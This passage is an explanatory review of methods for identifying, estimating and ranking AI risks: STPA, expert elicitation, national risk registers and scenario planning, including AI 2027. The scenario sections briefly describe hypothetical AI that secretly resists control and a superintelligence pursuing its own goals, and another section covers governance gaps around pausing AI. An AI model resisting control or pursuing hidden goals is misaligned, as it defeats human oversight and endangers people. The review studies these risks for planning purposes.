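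The amount of skilled work required is probably a bigger obstacle. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) points out that STPA is labour-intensive and depends heavily on experienced specialists. It proposes that language models do part of the analysis while people oversee the critical steps. That could make STPA practical for a small software team, but the team would still need someone who could tell when the model had left something out.

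### What AI developers do

Teams that build machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA, according to the same paper. At the companies developing frontier AI, the prominent ways of identifying risks are risk taxonomies and threat modelling, in which people map how a harm could come about. Bengio and colleagues mention Meta and Anthropic as users of threat modelling. They say that researchers have proposed fishbone diagrams and that STPA appears in the research literature.

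Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a developer plans to manage severe risks, including the thresholds at which it will add safeguards. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks did not fully match international risk management standards, and that there was little evidence of how well the frameworks worked.

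Ziosi and colleagues see a gap in the frameworks, many of which focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, with less systematic attention to what it has access to and how people deploy it. The power company would have the same gap if it tested only the agent's skill at scheduling, because the agent could pass every test without the company learning about the crew that reports urgent repairs by phone.

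Developers also tend to start this analysis late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety case for frontier AI, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. It criticizes AI researchers for mostly building this argument around a finished model, and contrasts this with aviation, where safety depends on engineering decisions throughout development, not just on successful test flights. An analysis that starts before training can still change the design.

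*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) applied a relative of STPA to the governance of AI companies. The method is designed for systems that are still little more than a written concept. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public documents and legislation to describe a typical developer that uses AI agents for its own programming. For each control action in the documents, they looked for the person or team responsible and the information that person or team would need.

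They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named executor:

- keeping the policy on access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work;
- reporting incidents.

The risk assessments and quarterly summaries correspond to legal obligations, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who is responsible for them. The documents also named someone with the authority to expand a deployment, but nobody with the authority to scale one back.

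Developers may nevertheless have people in these roles. The researchers had only public documents, and a company could easily assign someone to each task without saying so publicly. They also described a composite developer, so a gap in the composite may not exist at any particular company. Deciding what counted as a controller or a gap took judgement, and other analysts would probably have produced a somewhat different list. The researchers used language models to help with the analysis, though they reviewed the output. Developers could resolve much of the doubt with little effort by publishing the job titles of the people responsible.

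### Whether the methods suit general-purpose AI

Most of these methods come from work on machines with known parts and a known purpose. Ziosi and colleagues warn that frontier AI can strain methods made for bounded, predictable systems, because it is complex, has many uses and interacts with its surroundings in ways that are hard to trace. Jackson and colleagues call classical probabilistic risk assessment a poor fit without significant adaptation. It requires engineers to specify the possible failures in advance, but a language model can fail in ways that conceal the error, a new version can suddenly change the odds, and the harm depends partly on what users do. The workshop found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk.

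Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use fault trees, event trees, hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to analyze loss of control. Fault trees and event trees require an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. FMEA is better at finding failures in individual components than at finding harms that arise from interactions between them.

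Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, are more optimistic. They accept that many quantitative methods may work poorly for frontier AI, but argue that developers can still identify and manage hazards systematically, from a system's first design to its retirement. Researchers have also begun to adapt the older methods. Ziosi and colleagues describe one approach in which analysts trace pathways forwards from an AI system's capabilities, much as in an event tree, and backwards from possible harms, as in a fault tree.

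STPA avoids some of the difficulties because analysts need neither failure rates nor a broken part. However, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied it to a simple control arrangement and did not fully address systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training. They consider it an open question whether their framework would work for artificial general intelligence. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both this paper and the Carlucci study, so their shared preference for STPA should not count as two independent endorsements.

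Some of the disagreement comes from people analysing different things. A general-purpose model that anyone can use has no single process to map. Once a power company puts the same model in charge of scheduling repairs, analysts can list the orders, the people and the possible losses. The methods are therefore much more useful to a company deploying an AI system for a particular job than to a developer deciding whether to release a model to everyone. The developer could still analyse its own organisation and a few important uses, but that would leave out most of what users might do.

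How readily the pathways can be quantified also varies by risk. For cyberattacks, researchers have decades of information about real attackers and a standard way to divide an attack into steps, and they have built nine quantitative models. Carlucci and colleagues found no comparable way to divide loss of control into steps, and it also lacks a historical record.

The experts at the workshop expected to need several models of AI risk, built on different assumptions. If two models give different figures for the expected damage but the same precaution helps most in both, a decision-maker can still use them. The experts also cautioned that many current methods may give only a minimum estimate of the risk, because they cover only the scenarios somebody chose to include. A power company could reasonably use such an estimate to choose between fixing its map and hiring another engineer, but not to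 conclude that the agent is safe.

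## Estimating and ranking risks when experts disagree

The power company can search its logs to see how often the grid map was wrong, but no such log exists for AI catastrophes, so anyone who wants a probability has to ask people for estimates. The result depends a good deal on whom they ask and how they combine the answers.

### Delphi and IDEA

When experts give their estimates aloud in turn, the earlier answers can influence the later ones. The Delphi method, from which the conservation scans took their anonymous scoring, avoids this by collecting estimates privately. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each replies with an estimate and the reasons for it. The facilitator circulates all the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Someone who misread a question can correct the mistake without embarrassment,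 and nobody knows which argument came from the most senior person. But experts may also move towards the middle of the group without being persuaded by the arguments, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right.

The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for the four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert researches the question alone, then privately gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best guess.
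2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's figures without names and talk them through. The facilitator asks what people took the question to mean and what evidence they used, and doesn't push for agreement.
3. **Estimate.** Everyone gives a second set of figures, again in private.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second set with a formula.

Both methods need a question that everyone reads in the same way. "Will AI cause a major blackout?" is too vague. "Will a cyberattack carried out mainly by AI agents cut power to 100,000 British homes for two days before 2032?" is specific enough that experts who disagree are disagreeing about the same event.

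### Five estimates, three answers

Suppose five experts answer the blackout question with 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. (All figures in this example are invented.) The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, and the median is the middle answer. The third common method is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 1 to 9. The facilitator multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability.

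| Method | Original estimates | If the 50% becomes 90% | If the 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Median | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

The highest answer is about six times the lowest, and the choice of formula can change a ranking. If all five experts give a second risk a 4% chance, the blackout ranks first by the mean but second by the other two methods.

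No formula for combining estimates is right for every case. The mean makes sense if one of the five experts may understand the problem much better than the others and nobody can tell which, because it gives each expert a one-in-five chance of being right, including the one who said 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to confident low estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. The median ignores how far the highest and lowest estimates are from the rest. A facilitator should therefore choose the formula before seeing the estimates, and publish all five estimates with the result.

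### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to compare the 24 kinds of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons for them. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

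For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm meant, for example, up to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm meant up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

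MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and averages them, weighting each by its probability. In its example, a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic gives a score of 2.55.

The experts did all this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, in order of their chance of catastrophe:

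| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

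"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The experts thought that AI users and the wider public were most exposed to these risks, and that general-purpose AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for addressing them.

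The order within the top group means little because three of the five risks tie on average severity and the intervals overlap heavily. A different measure would also produce a different list. The experts gave misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave false information a lower chance, yet misalignment is not among the top five by average severity. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when the researchers asked everyone to name their three biggest concerns.

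### How much weight the figures can bear

The panel probably leans towards worry. Some members nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. Each expert also rated their own speciality, and people often choose to study a danger because they think it is serious. The panellists specialised in AI risk and had no known record of accurate forecasting. About 79% lived in Europe or North America.

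The definition of catastrophe creates a bigger problem. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they assess regulations. At that rate, a million deaths are equivalent to at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. One expert may have been picturing an engineered pandemic and another a very expensive year of cyberattacks, and the 21.5% figure doesn't distinguish between the two. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level of their own.

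The published figures are also means, which a few very high estimates can pull up, as in the blackout example. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the medians may well be lower.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The interval from 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. It would be just as narrow if the whole panel were wrong in the same way. Readers also can't safely combine the risks into one overall probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but these risks overlap and probably rise and fall together.

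The comparison between scenarios is also weaker than it looks. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points with mitigations, perhaps because the experts thought racing between developers was fairly easy to curb, or because a high figure has more room to fall. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The study is good evidence of what specialists fear and reasonable grounds for looking first at weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power, but a government shouldn't use its percentages to calculate a budget.

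### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long debate should narrow their disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Between June and October 2022, they had 169 people forecast threats to humanity. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

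The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams drawn from their own group, moved to mixed teams, and read another team's reasoning. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
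|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. A later project by some of the same researchers brought together 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI risk. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median for an AI catastrophe this century was still about 20%, and the sceptical group's about 0.1%. The disagreement seems to come more from different views about where the burden of proof lies than from missing information. Sceptics start from how rarely anything kills a large share of humanity, while the worried group starts from how unusual it would be to build something more capable than people.

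The tournament's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which Saeri and colleagues put at between 0.01% and 0.35%, are far lower than the Delphi panel's. The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths and the Delphi study defined it as one million deaths or $100 billion, so the gap doesn't show which group was more sensible.

### How the AI forecasts have turned out

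Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the forecasts on four about AI progress. Three concerned scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

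Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. This weakens the case for preferring superforecasters on AI, but it doesn't show that the experts' estimates of extinction risk were right. All four questions depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four. Neither group was clearly more accurate across the full set of resolved questions, which also covered other subjects. The more accurate forecasters also didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

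The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also describes how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Even with a fixed definition, changing the framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

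Forecast dates have also moved earlier. The median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey conducted a year before. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that central estimates for artificial general intelligence from prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power fell in the 2030s. They define this as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, expected it within one to four years. AI could displace many workers or help someone build a weapon well before it outperforms people at every task. After the misses of 2022, planners would be unwise to assume they have until 2047 to prepare.

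### Risk registers and the matrix

Governments also have to compare the risks of AI with those of floods, pandemics and power cuts, and many do so in a national risk register. The British government keeps a classified one, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register.

For each risk, a department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* defines as the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. Officials score the scenario for likelihood and impact and plot it on a five-by-five likelihood-impact matrix. The likelihood bands run from under 0.2% to over 25%, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition covers 95 risks and ranks a pandemic and the loss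 of drinking water as the most severe, with high likelihood and potentially catastrophic impact.

A minister can read a risk matrix quickly, but it can hide large differences in severity. Sam Hilton, a researcher at Cambridge, described the impact scale to a parliamentary inquiry in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*. Each step up meant roughly five times as many deaths or ten times the cost, but the scale stopped at 5, for anything above 1,000 deaths or £10 billion. If it had continued at the same rate, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8. With the scale capped at 5, an AI-assisted attack that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two million.

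The overall impact score also averaged several kinds of harm. A former chief scientific adviser told the same inquiry that this average was meaningless. The inquiry's report, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), concluded that the matrix could mislead people and give them false confidence.

### What the horizon and the floor leave out

Officials exclude some risks before they draw the matrix. The 2021 assessment looked only two years ahead, and Hilton reported that it left out any scenario less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that these limits exclude the kind of new and uncertain risks that advanced AI poses.

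The two-year horizon comes from older sources and is now only partly right. Since 2023 the government has used two years for malicious risks and five for others. The two-year period still applies to the risk of someone using AI as a weapon.

In one hypothetical case, criminals release an AI agent that spreads between companies' servers and that nobody can shut down. Analysts put the chance of this at 1 in 200,000 a year for 2027 and 2028, because the criminals can't yet get a suitable model, and at 1 in 100 a year from 2029. A two-year assessment would leave the risk out because it is below the matrix's minimum likelihood in both years. A five-year assessment would show a chance of about 3%, well inside the matrix. If officials wait until 2029 to add the risk, they will start planning when the danger has already arrived.

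The floor alone would exclude fewer risks than its critics suggest. A 5% chance over five years, the lowest figure in the Delphi study, is about 1 in 100 a year, or a thousand times the floor. Even the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the floor. AI risks fall below it when officials expect the danger to come later, or when they have so little data that they settle on a very low number. The Lords committee found that likelihood estimates for some risks were uncertain by a factor of at least ten, which is too uncertain to tell reliably whether a risk is above or below the floor.

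Officials have tended to add risks after they have occurred. Hilton points out that they added volcanic ash to the assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was likely. Disinformation first appeared in the 2020 register, after it had led people to attack 5G masts.

AI appears in the government's current assessments, but mostly as something that makes other risks worse. The 2026 register added cyberattacks on water, police systems and data infrastructure, and Defence Online (2026) reports that the update cites AI as a reason such attacks are spreading and becoming more sophisticated. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) separately covers 26 medium- to long-term risks. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the government treats AI as a chronic risk of this kind rather than as a possible sudden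 emergency. Officials therefore have a scenario to work from when preparing for a cyberattack on a water company, but probably not when preparing for loss of control of an AI system.

### Governments have to rank somehow

Defenders of the register can reply that a government with 95 risks and a limited budget will rank them somehow, even if it never writes the ranking down. Without an agreed method, ministers would probably fund whatever had been in the news. Ranking by severity alone would be no better, since a large asteroid would then come ahead of every flood.

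Roger Hargreaves, who directed the secretariat behind the assessment, defended the short horizon to the Lords committee, saying that officials can give a more nuanced account of a risk over a shorter period. Even Hilton considers the British process very good by international standards, and he adds that much of his criticism was possible only because the government had published its numbers.

This is a good argument for ranking, but it doesn't justify a two-year horizon or a scale that stops at 1,000 deaths. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." With little effort, officials could extend the scale, give a range for each likelihood, and score the quality of the evidence behind it, as a government review recommended in 2012. They could also record how fast each risk is changing. Germany,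 the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of a system by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which groups risks partly by how uncertain they are, so that guesses aren't presented as if they were as reliable as estimates of well-understood dangers.

Officials could also rank the risks separately by the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. Any risk near the top of all three lists deserves attention first. A risk whose rank varies widely between them, like the blackout, belongs on a separate list with a note on what the experts disagree about, and planners can assess it with methods that don't need a probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be terrible, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

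## Building scenarios to test plans against

A single scenario tests a plan in only one future, so planners usually write a small set of very different ones.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how British officials worked with more than 70 experts to build their first set of AI scenarios in 2023. One of their methods was morphological analysis, which is used to work out which outcomes of several uncertain factors could occur together.

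1. Choose the uncertainties. Officials looked for factors that were both important and hard to predict, and settled on AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics.
2. Define two extremes for each. Both had to be plausible by 2030.
3. Remove what doesn't fit. Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that were incoherent or implausible. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.
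4. Write each one up as a story.

Checking outcomes in pairs saves a lot of work. Suppose the team decides that the weakest AI could not spread through the whole economy. That judgement removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each still go either way. But if the judgement is wrong, the team has discarded a quarter of the combinations without examining them.

The June 2026 update has six uncertainties, because officials separated how widely people use AI from how many jobs it replaces. They scored each from 1 to 5. A 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. A 5 for security means AI mostly acts as intended, and a 5 for job displacement means it mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

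| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress has slowed, and defences mostly keep up with attackers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress has slowed, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best, which helps attackers | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
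| Transformation Economy | AI can do the same work, two US companies dominate, and many office workers lose their jobs | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system secretly resists control | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are only a rough guide. Slow Burn, for instance, scores 3 for access in its narrative but 2 in an annex.

Officials did not estimate how likely each scenario is. They argue that more data or calculation can't settle this kind of uncertainty. They also expect the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, so percentages that add up to 100 make little sense. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government so that departments can test policies against them. Probabilities that assume no intervention would be a poor guide to the real world.

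### One policy in two futures

Suppose ministers plan to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Colleges get five-year contracts to teach people how to audit AI systems and integrate them into businesses, and income tax pays for the courses. Officials test the plan in two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, in which AI has similar abilities.

| Part of the plan | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
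|---|---|---|
| Only people who have lost a job qualify | Reaches most of those who need it | Misses young people, because many sectors have almost stopped hiring beginners |
| Colleges teach AI auditing and integration | Leads to jobs in a growing field | Leads to few jobs, because most new work needs manual skill, physical presence or human contact |
| Contracts last five years | Causes little trouble | Ties colleges to the wrong courses when sudden layoffs begin in 2029 |
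| Income tax pays | Revenue rises with wages | Revenue falls while welfare spending rises |

Officials could open the scheme to people who have never had an office job and shorten the contracts to a year. Both changes are fairly cheap and would do little harm in Augmented Growth. The funding is harder to fix, because most AI profits go abroad in Transformation Economy, which would limit what ministers could raise by taxing them instead. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs in that scenario, so ministers would also need a plan for supporting the other half.

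The test identifies weak points, but officials still have to decide whether the scheme is worth having. They would also test it against the other three scenarios. In Slow Burn, for example, few workers need retraining, but those who do often take large pay cuts.

The Government Office for Science recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the second, they add a shock to a scenario, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone relied on. Planners can also rate a government's response capabilities against the whole set of scenarios, or have people act one out.

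Departments can adapt the scenarios too. The Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it assumed advanced AI would arrive and wanted to know how the health system would cope. AI's progress since then makes that reasonable, but the department left out Slow Burn, in which a market crash in 2028 wipes out many AI start-ups. A hospital that relies on one of those start-ups for its software would benefit from having planned for that.

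### Narrower and wider sets

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, concentrates on how capable AI will be. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four trajectories:

- **Progress stalls:** AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- **Progress slows:** AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
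- **Progress continues:** AI does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- **Progress accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own.

For each trajectory, they rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics. They also add two variants of each trajectory, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". Like the British officials, they give no probabilities. They could not rule out any of the four trajectories based on the evidence they collected up to October 2025.

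The trajectories have since become easier to narrow down. By December 2026 the strongest models' software work was already close to the level projected for 2030 in the "slows" trajectory. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described. Their set is easy to update because it covers little besides the pace of AI progress, so a department that uses it has to supply its own assumptions about who controls AI, who uses it for attacks and who loses work.

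The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its scenarios by cutting 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG ruled out combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the remaining ones. The result, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

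Some of the exclusions are debatable. The team dropped any arms race between the US and China that begins before AI can automate AI research, although governments could start racing because they expect AI to reach that point. It also left out the case in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less important to policymakers than misuse. A ministry using the set to decide whether to restrict such models would therefore have no scenario in which releasing them goes well.

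In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, investment dries up and progress levels off by late 2026, and neither has happened. One of its endings is still useful because it could happen with or without a plateau. In that ending, a company releases a model for anyone to download, outsiders remove its safeguards a few months later, and criminals use it to attack small businesses and local governments.

### "AI 2027" and its grades

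*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one detailed story about OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival. It assumes that AI will take over programming and then AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability. The story has two endings, one in which the leading developers slow down and humanity keeps control, and another in which they race on and a superintelligence with its own goals kills everyone.

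AI 2027 was written one period at a time, then scrapped and started again. Unlike the British officials, its writers were aiming for predictive accuracy. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can call it the most likely year and still think AGI probably won't arrive then.

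In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by early 2026. They put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

These grades depend on how the results are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from about 65% to 75%. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that an 80% score for company finances was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the prediction, and valuations.

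Johannes Haus, a consultant, split the story into 66 testable claims and until recently put progress at about 70% of the predicted pace. His *AI 2027 tracker* lists the evidence for and against each claim, and what would change the claim's status. Haus has no connection to the authors, but his figure is not fully independent of theirs because he uses their grades as one of his reference points.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues became more confident in fast progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the story. This is compatible with the 75% grade because that grade covers many other measures. They now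 expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers during 2027.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR had measured only how far AI speeds up AI research. The scenario also depends on the next step, from automated AI research to AI that matches experts at everything. Sceptics mostly doubt that step, because developers may struggle to collect data in other fields.

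Other critics objected to the whole exercise. The linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), a summary of the magazine's review. The magazine found the forecast largely right about AI companies' revenue, data-centre spending, electricity use, and AI's coding and hacking abilities, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory developments. A planner could therefore reasonably use the story's technical milestones, but would need another source for how politics and work might change.

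This checking was possible because the story was detailed. A vague prediction such as "AI will advance quickly" would have been impossible to grade, and few people would have bothered to argue with it. The staff of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had predicted slower progress and found the story far-fetched. A year later, the company wrote that many of the story's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

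Each detailed event added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all 20 happen is about 12%.

### How scenarios mislead planners

Readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing, even though it is less likely to come true. Avin (2024) warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that popular fiction about AI can fix people's attention on extreme or implausible futures and crowd out subtler ones, partly because its writers have to entertain. "AI 2027" rests on far more research than a film does, but it also tells a story, and its title names a specific year, so it could have a similar effect. Planners who use it should also read an equally detailed scenario in which events go differently. Its authors planned to offer prizes for the best alternatives.

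Other planners pick whichever future seems most moderate. Augmented Growth is the third of the five British scenarios and the most pleasant, so a busy department could easily treat it as the official expectation. But moderate expectations have been a poor guide to AI so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters, like those in the 2022 tournament, had underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026.

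Sarma and colleagues advise against building plans around comfortable futures, and argue that preparing for a hard scenario often helps in easier ones too. There are exceptions, since preparing for Take-Off would do little for a hospital whose software supplier goes bankrupt in Slow Burn. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that AI investment and progress will continue, and don't develop a scenario of lasting stagnation.

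Scenarios also go out of date. The British set from 2023 included one called "AI Disappoints". By 2026 officials thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and rewrote it as "Slow Burn". In that version, AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030, but by December 2026 a surge of progress in mathematics had already made this look doubtful. A department should probably review its set every six months and put the date of the evidence on the cover.

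A set of scenarios can overemphasize one kind of threat even if each scenario is sensible. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios for its emergency agencies, and 12 of them concerned terrorism. The others were a flu pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. An agency that prepared equally for all 15 would have spent four-fifths of its effort preparing for terrorism.

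None of the British AI scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption, although the Government Office for Science accepts that law, culture or limited access could produce that combination. Planners can find such gaps by sorting their scenarios in a table, for example by whether the harm is deliberate or accidental and whether it is sudden or slow. Each empty cell should get a scenario or a written reason for not having one.

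### Whether to attach forecasts

Sarma and colleagues want planners to combine scenarios with forecasts. They argue that decision-makers often ignore forecasts because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular decision would change that chance. Forecasters could instead estimate how events would differ under each scenario or policy. Planners could also name observations that would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects unaided. Otherwise, a department might keep planning for Slow Burn long after events had diverged from it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose questions already help track whether AI is developing roughly as described in "AI 2027".

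The main argument for keeping forecasts out is that people stop preparing for a scenario once it is given a low probability. A workshop can also spend its whole day arguing about the probability. And forecasts change faster than governments can. The "AI 2027" team moved its dates later during 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A department that reordered its scenarios each time would have reversed course twice in little more than a year.

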